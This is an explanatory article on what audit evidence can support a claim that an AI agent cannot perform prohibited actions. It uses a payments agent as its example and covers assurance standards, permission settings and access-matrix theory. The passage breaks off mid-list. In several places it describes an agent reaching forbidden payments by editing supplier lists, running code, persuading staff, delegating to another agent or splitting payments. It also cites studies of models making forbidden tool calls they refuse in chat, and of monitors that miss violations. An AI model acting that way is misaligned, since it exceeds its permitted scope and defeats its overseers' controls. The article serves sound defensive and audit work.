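# What counts as audit evidence that an AI agent cannot perform prohibited actions

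## Audits, evidence and AI agents: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or payment services. Companies that use agents usually forbid them certain actions. An agent that handles invoices may have to keep to a list of approved suppliers, and one that answers customers may have to keep their data inside the firm. A prohibited action is any action or effect that a stated policy forbids the agent to bring about. Many companies also tell regulators, auditors and customers that the agent *cannot* do what the policy forbids. An incapability claim is a statement of this kind that names the prohibited action and the conditions under which the agent cannot perform it.

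Deciding what evidence would support the claim that an AI agent cannot perform prohibited actions is partly a software question and partly an auditing one. Auditors have long tested what companies say about themselves, and they have settled terms for how strong a piece of evidence is. Those terms were developed for money and inventory, so applying them to a system whose next step depends on a model's output takes some work.

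### How an agent acts

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. A developer first gives the model a list of tools that describes each tool and its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, or tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Software around the model reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops making requests. The model receives the tool descriptions and the results, but never the code that runs the operations.

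In the invoice agent, the model emits a request to pay £2,300 to supplier 4417. The company's software may first check whether the supplier is on the approved list. If it goes ahead, it sends an instruction to a payment service with a credential, such as a key or token, that shows on whose authority the instruction comes. The payment service then accepts or rejects the instruction.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, illustrate that last step. A server that protects a resource must check that each access token is valid and was issued for that server. It answers an invalid or expired token with the error code 401, and should answer a valid token with too narrow a scope (too few permissions) with a 403. After a 403, software acting for a user should request a token with a wider scope and try again, so what the agent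 can do may depend on who approves the wider scope. Authorization is also optional in the protocol, so a company's use of the protocol to connect its agent does not show whether anything checks the agent's requests.

A forbidden payment can fail because the model does not request it, because the surrounding software does not run it, or because the payment service rejects it. An auditor needs to know which of these the company is relying on. Tests in which the model does not request the payment do not show how the payment service would handle such a request. A rule inside the payment service blocks the payment whatever the model requests, provided the agent has no other way to move money. Which checks can work also depends on where a tool runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the customer's software ordinarily sees the request only after the operation has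 finished, so a check in that software would come too late to stop it.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence about a company's claim and then states a conclusion, so that other people can trust the claim more than they could on the company's word alone. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the general international rules for claims outside financial accounts. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 still applies to all assurance engagements except those on sustainability and audits or reviews of historical financial information. It would therefore cover assurance on a claim that an AI agent cannot perform prohibited actions.

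Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the company that runs the agent, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner, usually an auditor, tests the claim against criteria, the benchmarks used to judge it. The intended users, perhaps a regulator or a large customer, rely on the conclusion. In an attestation engagement, the company evaluates its own agent and the practitioner tests the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner evaluates the agent.

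A lot of outside work on agents falls short of an audit. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps the client has agreed to in advance and reports the findings without a conclusion. If a company pays a security firm to run two hundred agreed attack prompts and list the outcomes, it gets the result of each prompt but no conclusion that the agent cannot perform prohibited actions.

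Before accepting an assurance engagement, the practitioner has to establish that certain preconditions hold:

- The parties have suitable roles.
- The subject is identifiable, and people can measure or evaluate it consistently.
- The criteria are suitable, and the intended users have access to them.
- The practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence that the conclusion needs.
- The conclusion will appear in a written report.
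- The engagement has a rational purpose.

If one of these is missing and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the work unless the law requires it. The same applies if the client restricts access so heavily that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion.

For agents, the criteria are likely to be the hardest part to get right. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "The agent behaves responsibly" would therefore fail. "From January to June, the agent could not release a payment from account A to any payee absent from list B" is much better, because two auditors could test it separately and expect to agree. It may still be incomplete. If the agent can add names to list B, the criterion omits something any user of the report would want to know. If suitable criteria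 exist for only one aspect of the subject, the practitioner may limit the engagement to that aspect, and may need to make clear in the report that the conclusion covers nothing else.

Engagements also come at two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the company's statement about its agent is fair in all material respects. The practitioner must look into the controls behind the statement, evaluate their design, and confirm that the company has put them in place, which requires more than asking the staff. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Instead of evaluating controls, the practitioner can just consider the process by which the company prepared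 the statement.

Limited assurance covers a wide range, and the IAASB attaches no numbers to it. The lowest acceptable level must still be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and the highest is just short of reasonable assurance. A reader has to look at the procedures in the report to judge how much assurance the conclusion gives. Criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one, and vice versa. A practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

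Even reasonable assurance is less than absolute. The IAASB's reasons include selective testing, the inherent limits of internal control, and evidence that is mostly "persuasive rather than conclusive". An assurance report therefore can't support an unqualified claim that an AI agent cannot perform prohibited actions.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

*AS 1105* is the most useful text for a fuller account of what makes evidence good. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit corporation that the US Congress set up to oversee audits of public companies. AS 1105 binds auditors of financial statements, not people who examine AI agents, but its basic terms match those of ISAE 3000. Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, including information that contradicts management's assertions.

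The auditor must obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it. The higher the risk, the more evidence the auditor needs, and the better the evidence, the less corroboration it requires. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if a hundred test runs never gave the agent an occasion to pay anyone, ten thousand similar runs would not be better evidence of whether it can make payments.

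Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which consists of its relevance and reliability. Relevance depends on whether a procedure tests the claim directly, on its timing, and on the level of detail. A test of whether the agent leaks email is irrelevant to a claim about payments. A monthly total of payments is not detailed enough to show a payment to one forbidden payee.

Reliability depends on where the information comes from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB gives four general rules, illustrated here with examples from the invoice agent.

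| General rule | Example for an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than internal sources alone. | The bank's own record of payments from the account, rather than the company's dashboard of agent activity |
| The company's information is more reliable when its controls over that information are effective. | An export of the agent's permission settings from a system that blocks any change without a second person's approval, where the auditor has tested the block |
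| Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. | The auditor submits a payment to an unapproved supplier with the agent's credentials and sees the refusal, rather than hearing about it from an engineer |
| Original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions. | The log entries in the payment service itself, rather than a screenshot of them in a slide deck |

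The rules can conflict. A bank's payment record comes from an independent source, but if the company downloads it and passes it on, the company could have altered it. The PCAOB has added a paragraph to AS 1105 for this situation, which requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then to test either the information or the controls over it. According to the PCAOB (2025), the change applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, though the board has also described circumstances in which it will not treat the lack of a separate test as a breach. For information the company produces itself, the auditor must test both accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, because an activity log can omit an important entry even if every entry it contains is true.

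Methods of gathering evidence also differ in strength. Inquiry, or asking people, is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works, so an auditor needs more than an engineer's assurance that the agent has no access to a system. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and the PCAOB warns that people may carry out a process differently when watched. In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently. The choice of items to test also matters. An auditor may test every item, which is practical when software can do the checking, or draw a sample. If the auditor instead selects payments that look suspicious, the results apply only to those payments.

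ISA 500, the international counterpart of AS 1105, is under revision. The IAASB (2026) published its proposals in August, with comments due on 15 December 2026, and chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas they now need only consider them. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. Information would become audit evidence only once the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so agent logs that a company hands over would not yet count. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. The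 new rules would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, roughly from the middle of 2029.

### Design evidence and operating evidence

Auditors distinguish design evidence, which shows that a control would prevent the prohibited action if it worked as described, from operating evidence, which shows that the control did work over a stated period. They separate the two because a well-designed control may never have been switched on, or may have worked in spring and failed in autumn.

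The distinction is easiest to see in SOC 2 reports, which many technology suppliers give their customers. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the controls on one date. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that such a report can attest only to how the controls are designed and that they are in place. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests how the controls operated over a period, often by sampling. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the example of sampling departed employees and confirming that the company revoked their access. An auditor of AI agents could similarly sample the tools that a company has withdrawn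 from an agent and confirm that the agent's access to them was revoked.

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on a British cloud hosting company for the year to 31 July 2025, contains opinions on both the design and the operation of the company's controls. The auditor concludes that the controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively", and that they did operate effectively. ANS runs partly on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For both opinions, the auditor assumed, without checking, that the necessary controls at Microsoft and at ANS's customers were working. A company whose agent runs on another firm's model and servers could get a clean opinion on the same terms, even if the auditor never examined the control that blocks the forbidden action.

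Operating evidence is also harder to get for a prohibition than for a routine task. When employees leave, the company should revoke their access, and the auditor can sample those departures to check that it did. A block on unapproved payees leaves a trace only when someone tries to pay one. After a year without attempts, the payment records look the same whether the block worked or was missing. The auditor can try to pay an unapproved payee, but a refusal shows only that the block stopped that attempt on that day.

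### What happened and what could not happen

Financial audits are mostly about the past. The PCAOB's list of assertions for financial statements includes that assets exist at a given date, that recorded transactions occurred, and that no transactions are missing from the accounts. Auditors can check such assertions against outside records, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance or a supplier's copy of an invoice. Auditors sometimes have to judge the future, as with estimates of value, but the IAASB expects less objective evidence for these judgments than for historical information. The ANS auditor warns against projecting the conclusions forward, since conditions change and compliance can deteriorate.

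An incapability claim is about what could not happen. Suppose the invoice agent made 4,000 payments last year and the auditor traces every one to an approved supplier. That is excellent evidence that the agent paid no one else, but much weaker evidence that it could not have done so. The auditor would find the same thing if the agent had been able to pay anyone but no invoice, instruction or error had ever led it to try.

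## What it means to say that an agent cannot do something

A hypothetical company runs a payments agent that reads invoices from a shared mailbox, matches them to purchase orders and pays them from account A. To make a payment, the model calls the pay_supplier tool with a supplier number and an amount. A payment service then looks up the supplier's bank details and sends the money. The procurement team maintains the list of approved suppliers, list B. The company tells its auditor and customers that the agent "cannot pay anyone outside the approved supplier list".

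That sentence could mean any of four things:

- The model lacks the skill to make such a payment.
- The model has the skill, but the agent has no access to anything that could send money to an unlisted payee.
- The agent can request the payment, but something would block it.
- Nothing would block the payment, but the model would decline to request it.

All four are compatible with a year of clean payment records, and an auditor would have to look in a different place for each.

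### Skill, access, blocks and refusals

The payments agent plainly has the skill to pay an unlisted payee, since this takes the same kind of request as paying a listed one. Its first successful payment to an approved supplier all but refutes the claim that it lacks this skill. A lack of skill is a better basis for "cannot" when the forbidden act is difficult, such as forging the bank's digital signature. Even then, a newer model or a better prompt could make the claim false.

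Access is separate from skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she is in no position to do it now. An agent without a payment credential is in much the same position, and it needs no new skill if someone gives it one. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, calls the resources and opportunities in a system's environment "available affordances". It distinguishes these from the system's capabilities and recommends auditing any proposed change to the affordances. The claim that the payments agent lacks access is true only if the agent has no route to an unlisted payee, including routes that nobody thinks of as payment tools.

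With a block, the agent can request a prohibited payment, but the payment service refuses it. This holds if, for every payment, the service checks the bank account that will actually receive the money against a list the agent can't change. It fails if, for example, the service lets payments through whenever the list is offline. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design based on this idea, which treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and puts enforcement entirely outside it.

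Sometimes the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to pay only listed suppliers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this arrangement in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for agents. Some of the benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, and the policy exists only as text in the model's instructions. Compliance then depends entirely on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes.

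### Why "would decline" means "will not"

According to the conditional analysis, a long-standing theory in philosophy, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this theory to AI. On their account, a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For an audit, "trying" can mean that the model makes whatever requests would best get the money to the unlisted supplier. If the agent lacks the skill or the access, or if the payment service blocks it, the payment still fails. If the only obstacle was that the model would decline, the payment goes through, and the company should have said that its agent *will not* pay unlisted suppliers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between capabilities (what a system can do)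 and propensities (what it tends to do).

In a well-known objection to the conditional analysis, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red candy, who would take a piece if they chose to but is unable to choose to. Perhaps training could make a model equally averse to forbidden payments, and people might then ordinarily say that the agent "cannot" make them. This would not help the company much, because the auditor would still need evidence that nothing the agent is likely to read could lead the model to request a forbidden payment.

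Experiments so far suggest that refusals are much less fixed than Lehrer's aversion. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting transfers to get round it. In their example, a model without tools answered a request to move $2,000 with "I cannot transfer $2,000". When it had a transfer tool and nothing enforced the limit, it sent two transfers of $1,000. When the bank enforced the limit, the model requested the full $2,000 and the bank blocked it. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in text, but with tools it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 percent of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The models are old, and the results deserve some caution because the model's first request in this example differed with and without enforcement.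 It should have been the same, since the researchers had switched off randomness and given the model the same information both times.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five open models. When given tools, each model made a forbidden tool call on between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in chat. The prompts were not identical, since the versions with tools mentioned them explicitly. Safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate of forbidden tool calls from 25 to 3 percent for one model, but only from 63 to 39 percent for another.

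Stronger models can be better at resisting violations. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation tested, and describes that agent as safe "because the model behaves, not because a monitor caught anything". This is good evidence that the agent will not commit those violations in the situations tested, but it is no evidence that anything would block the agent if it tried.

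Even a model that always follows its instructions can't decline a payment it has no way of recognising as forbidden. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tool calls that break a policy because of facts that appear nowhere in what the agent sees. For example, if procurement removed a supplier from list B this morning and the agent is using yesterday's copy, it will pay that supplier even though it is following its instructions exactly.

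### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can give for the safety of an AI system into four categories. The paper is about catastrophes, but the categories also apply to payments. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. It rests mainly on tests of what the model can do. A control argument is that the system could not cause the harm given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't. The fourth category, deference, relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers and does not correspond to any meaning of "cannot".

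| What "cannot" means | True for the payments agent if | False if | Argument it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | The model fails even with help, tools and no checks | It can fill in a payment request | Inability |
| Has no access | No tool, credential or network route leads to an unlisted payee | Any such route is open | Control |
| Would be blocked | A check outside the agent stops every such payment | The agent can avoid the check, switch it off or change the list | Control |
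| Would decline | The model never requests such a payment in the conditions of use | Any input in those conditions leads it to make the request | Trustworthiness |

Missing access and blocks both count as control because they depend on arrangements that someone could change. A control argument rests on the assumption that some of the AI systems and users involved will pursue their best available strategy for causing the harm. This makes the argument demanding, but the auditor doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues thought that effective control measures were probably achievable without fundamental research advances, but that cautious trustworthiness arguments for advanced AI would probably need them.

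A control argument can still rely on trust in some other component. In one example, a watchdog model monitors an agent. The argument doesn't depend on trusting the agent or its user, but it does depend on the watchdog being reliable, which needs its own trustworthiness argument. If our company's "block" is a second AI model that reviews payments, the claim that the agent cannot make a prohibited payment depends partly on what that model will do.

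Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, draw the boundaries differently. Their "capability-limited" claims are either control-based, such as limits on tools or network access, or intrinsic to the model. They count refusal by an outside filter as control-based, which fits the table above, but they count trained refusal as intrinsic, alongside inability. One of their examples of an intrinsic argument combines the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it with the claim that training makes it refuse "across tested scenarios". The first claim would still hold after a change of prompt or further training, but the second might not. Lee and colleagues say that their categories may overlap, so this grouping is consistent with their scheme, but it would be a mistake in an audit because observed refusals would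 count as evidence of inability.

### Why the prohibition must name effects

Suppose the company's policy says that the agent must not call pay_supplier for a payee not on list B. This rule is precise, and software can check it on every call. But the agent has at least five ways to obey it and still get money to someone the company never approved.

If the agent also helps to register new suppliers, it may be able to edit the list of approved suppliers. It could then add a payee and pay it, or replace an approved supplier's bank details with someone else's. The payment service would find a match on the list and send the money. To rule this out, the policy has to cover bank accounts as well as supplier names, and state who must approve an entry before it takes effect.

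Removing the pay_supplier tool may not stop an agent from making payments if it can still run code. The agent could use code to send an instruction directly to the payment service, provided it can reach the service over the network and find a working credential. A list of the agent's tools would include "code execution" but would not show that the agent could make payments this way.

The agent could also persuade an employee to pay, for example by emailing an accounts clerk that a supplier has changed banks and that today's invoice needs paying by hand. Clymer and colleagues hold that an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. By a similar test, the agent would have caused the clerk's payment.

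Requiring people to approve the agent's actions may not stop every unsafe one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. With the researchers' own display, which explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, volunteers approved 24 percent. A clerk who knows the suppliers might do better than unpaid volunteers, but the company can't assume that people will catch unsafe requests.

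In another case, the payments agent passes the job to a treasury agent with wider permissions. If the treasury agent may pay anyone on request, the two can complete the job without either breaking its own rules. Clymer and colleagues address this by first examining what each subsystem could do alone, then what several could do together. For our company, the claim has to cover every agent that accepts requests from the payments agent.

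Finally, the agent could split one forbidden payment into several permitted ones. If the policy allows refunds of up to £100 to customers who aren't on list B, the agent could send one of them £2,000 as twenty £100 refunds. Checking each payment separately would miss this, but keeping a running total for each payee would catch it. Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent on a comparable problem, and in 22 of 60 runs it combined permitted steps in a way that exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether each step fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combination of steps eliminated the violations.

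Some violations can be detected only by comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the hidden reasons influence which free slots it offers, each message looks harmless on its own, and detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with the same free slots but different reasons. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind, because each run complies with the policy on its own. Evidence that an agent cannot let confidential information affect what it discloses would therefore have to include comparisons between runs.

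The payments policy should forbid the effect, which is money from account A reaching an unapproved bank account through the agent's involvement. It should also name the tools, because software has to check specific calls and the auditor has to know which ones. Refusal alone is not enough because, as *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out, it is all or nothing, whereas a safe action needs a limit on its scope. For a payment, that limit would cover the payee, the account and the total amount.

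### Auditable claims

A better policy still doesn't tell an auditor how to reach a verdict. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable from named writers
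4. the decision rule

A record is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote it or could alter it. The definition adapts the preconditions for an assurance engagement and uses the policy as the criteria.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim such as "every payment the agent released from January to June went to an account that was approved at the time." The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish even one payment to an unapproved account. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every payment and each of them complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. For instance, if the supplier database lost its change history for March, the auditor might be unable to tell whether a payee was approved on the day of payment. Zhao and colleagues use a worked case about emails and a set of proofs to show what such records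 can establish. They leave responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

These verdicts are about what an agent did. A verdict of "contradicted" also applies to the company's claim, because an agent that made a forbidden payment was able to make one. But a verdict of "supported" does not, because the agent may never have tried. Zhao and colleagues note that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. A claim about what the agent could do therefore needs four additions.

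The first is a statement of conditions. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) ask developers to specify the system, its safeguards, how people will use it and the assumptions behind the argument. For the payments agent, this means specifying the model version, instructions, tools, credentials and connected agents.

The claim also has to describe the attacker. Few payment systems would withstand collusion between the people who approve suppliers and the people who run the payment service, but an outsider who sends a fake invoice is a much weaker opponent. The company should say who the attacker is, what access they have and how much effort they can make, and should assume that the agent itself will try its hardest to make the payment.

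A claim that an agent cannot do something needs a time limit because models, software and attack methods change. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and require a new safety case once improvements use up that allowance.

The last addition is a tolerated probability, since no audit can bring the risk to zero. As an illustration, Clymer and colleagues set the limit at one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes, so the limit for a misdirected invoice can reasonably be much looser. The 1 percent below is only an example, and the company and the users of the report would have to agree on the figure.

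### The payments claim in full

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The agent cannot pay anyone outside the approved supplier list. |
| Policy and version | Payments policy, version 4. No money may leave account A for an unapproved bank account through the agent's involvement. An account is approved only if it belongs to a supplier on list B and two procurement staff approved its details. The agent must not call pay_supplier for any other account, change list B, or bring about a forbidden payment through code, a person, another agent or a series of smaller payments. This version has no exemption for refunds. |
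| Actions and period | Every payment from account A, by any route, that would have been unlikely without the agent's direct involvement, from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Conditions | The model version, instructions, tools, credentials, network access and connected agents in a dated inventory |
| Attacker | The agent pursues its best strategy for making a forbidden payment. Outsiders can send it any invoice or email and can deceive one employee, with up to 200 hours of skilled work. Collusion between procurement staff and dishonesty at the bank are excluded. |
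| Time limit | The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as anything in the inventory changes. |
| Tolerated probability | At most 1 percent that one or more forbidden payments occur during the period |
| Records and writers | Account statements (the bank); accepted and rejected payments (the payment service, run by a separate team); changes to list B (the supplier database, run by procurement); permissions of the agent and everything it can instruct (the identity team); attempts to make forbidden payments (an outside tester) |
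| Decision rule | Contradicted if a forbidden payment occurred, or if the tester made one within the stated conditions. Supported if the records cover every known route, the controls on each route withstood testing and operated throughout the period, and the auditor judges the remaining risk to be within 1 percent. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing evidence named. |

The decision rule is deliberately strict about a single forbidden payment. An event with an estimated 1 percent chance can happen even if the estimate was right, but customers who had read "cannot" would hardly accept that defence. An agent can, however, pay an approved supplier twice, or pay a false invoice from one, without contradicting the claim.

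## Permission settings as evidence

For the payments claim, the identity team has to supply the permissions of the agent and of everything it can instruct. Unlike a year of payments with no violations, these settings can show what the agent could do, because they exist whether or not it ever attempts a forbidden payment. But they are easy to misread, because each setting governs one component and a forbidden payment can pass through several.

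### What the auditor reads

Suppose the payments agent also updates suppliers' addresses and phone numbers, so the company has given it a tool for editing supplier records. The agent's permission settings are in at least five places, often managed by different teams.

| Setting | What it controls | Entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool manifest | The tools the model can request and the inputs they take | read_mailbox, update_supplier, pay_supplier, email_staff |
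| Role | The operations that company systems accept from the agent's account | Read and edit supplier records; request payments; email staff |
| Credentials | The keys and tokens the agent's software holds | One token each for the mail server, the supplier database and the payment service |
| Network rules | The machines the agent's software can connect to | Those same three systems |
| Approval gates | The actions that wait for a person | Payments above £10,000 |

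Permission settings can conflict. For example, a tool may be gone from the manifest while its token still works. The role, the credentials and the network rules therefore deserve more weight than the manifest, because systems outside the agent enforce them. The auditor should export these settings from those systems, because the developers' files may describe a configuration that nobody deployed. Even then, the export is accurate only until someone changes a setting.

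A manifest can still show that an agent has more permissions than its task requires. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the manifest shows that a firm's agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

Approval gates need the closest reading because "Ask a person before paying more than £10,000" in a compliance document may describe either a rule in the payment service or a line in the model's instructions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats only the rule outside the model as a control. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window is also weak evidence. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite, such a click is not authorization by itself, and the software must tie it to a permission from a separate authorization server. Muruaga's design goes further and ties each approval to one exact action, target and set of parameters,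 so that approval of one payment cannot release another.

### Why a missing permission counts for more than good behaviour

An agent might handle any number of test invoices without requesting a forbidden payment and still request one on the next invoice. This doesn't matter if the payment service would refuse the request and the agent has no other way to move money. The auditor can check the settings to see which requests the service accepts from this agent, and then test directly whether the service behaves that way.

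Muruaga applies this reasoning to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Such instructions can lead an agent to email documents to outsiders only if it has an external email tool. Muruaga cites a contest in which all 13 leading models complied with some of 272,000 injection attacks, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, an outsider who sent a thousand invoices containing typical attacks could expect about five to work.

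A missing permission is evidence that an agent cannot perform a prohibited action only if something outside the model enforces the restriction and the restriction blocks every way of producing the prohibited effect. Enforcement is fairly easy to check, but finding every way to produce the effect is much harder.

### The access matrix

Computer scientists have studied the problem of routes since the 1970s, using a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object (a file, service or account). The cell P[s, o] holds the set of rights that subject s has over object o. For the payments company, part of the matrix looks like this:

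| | Supplier records | Payment service | Account A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | read, edit | request | |
| Payment service | read | | pay |
| Accounts clerk | read | | pay |
| Procurement staff | read, edit | | |

The agent's cell for account A is empty, so an auditor could truthfully report that the agent has no right to pay anyone from that account.

Rights can change, however, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled these changes as commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in the matrix and, if they are, carries out operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command can let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would enter that right in a cell that lacked it.

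Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe. They showed that a set of commands can imitate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A line of subjects represents the tape, with each subject owning the next. A subject's rights over itself represent the symbol at its position and, if the machine is reading there, the machine's current state. Each command carries out one move. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine will reach that state.

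An auditor would usually ask a narrower question, such as whether this agent can ever obtain the right to pay from this account. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that no algorithm can answer that question in every case either. They also found and repaired two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 paper, but neither affects its main theorem.

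A particular system can still be proved safe despite the theorem, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. Imitating a Turing machine requires a tape that can always grow, so the commands must be able to keep creating subjects. Without creation, a system with g rights, m subjects and n objects has at most 2^(gmn) possible matrices, and a program could in principle examine them all, though the worst cases may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for checking safety in systems where each command performs a single operation, but they thought such systems too simple to be realistic.

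Other restrictions allow faster answers. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, studied a model in which rights spread only in a few fixed ways, and their method runs in time proportional to the size of the system. They wanted precise methods because people kept breaking into supposedly secure systems within hours. The protection rules in those systems looked simple but could interact in extremely complex ways that informal arguments missed.

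A company with a fixed set of accounts, services and agents can stay within these restricted cases. A platform where agents start other agents and give them rights may fall outside them, because agents can then be created without limit. The company would have to cap the number of agents or restrict how they pass on rights before anyone could guarantee that the analysis always reaches an answer.

### Confused deputies

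The payments agent can cause a forbidden payment without obtaining the right to pay from account A. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the same kind of failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

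Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its own permission for the statistics and was meant to use the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one a given request relied on. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone with less authority can get it to misuse its own authority.

The payment service is one too. If the agent has changed the bank details of a supplier on list B, the service uses its own authority over account A to pay an account that the agent chose.

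Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and authorizes its use. At the payments company, approval by two procurement staff could produce a token that specifies the supplier's bank account, and the service would pay only accounts specified in such tokens. The agent could pass a token to the service but not change the account in it, so editing the supplier's record would no longer redirect money.

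The access matrix can represent a confused deputy if someone adds a suitable command. Harrison and colleagues did this for "indirect" reading, in which one subject reads a file through another. Their command enters the right to read in the first subject's cell and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends up unchanged, but the right's brief appearance counts as a leak. An auditor could write a similar command for the agent and account A, but would first have to notice that the payment service trusts the supplier records, which an export of permissions would not normally show.

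### Computing effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can bring about through its own rights and those of the systems and people it can influence. To compute them, the auditor starts with the agent's direct rights, which form the set E₀. The auditor also needs rules that describe how other systems and people respond to what the agent does. Each rule has the form "if the agent can bring about X and Y, it can also bring about Z". The auditor then repeats one step:

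Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ together with every Z whose conditions are all in Eₖ

The sets only grow and the list of effects is finite, so the procedure must stop. It ignores the possibility that the agent loses a right along the way, so it may report a route that doesn't work in practice, but it won't miss a route that follows from the rules.

Three rules matter here:

- **Records:** If the agent can edit a supplier's record, it can set the bank account in it, because the database has a single permission for all fields.
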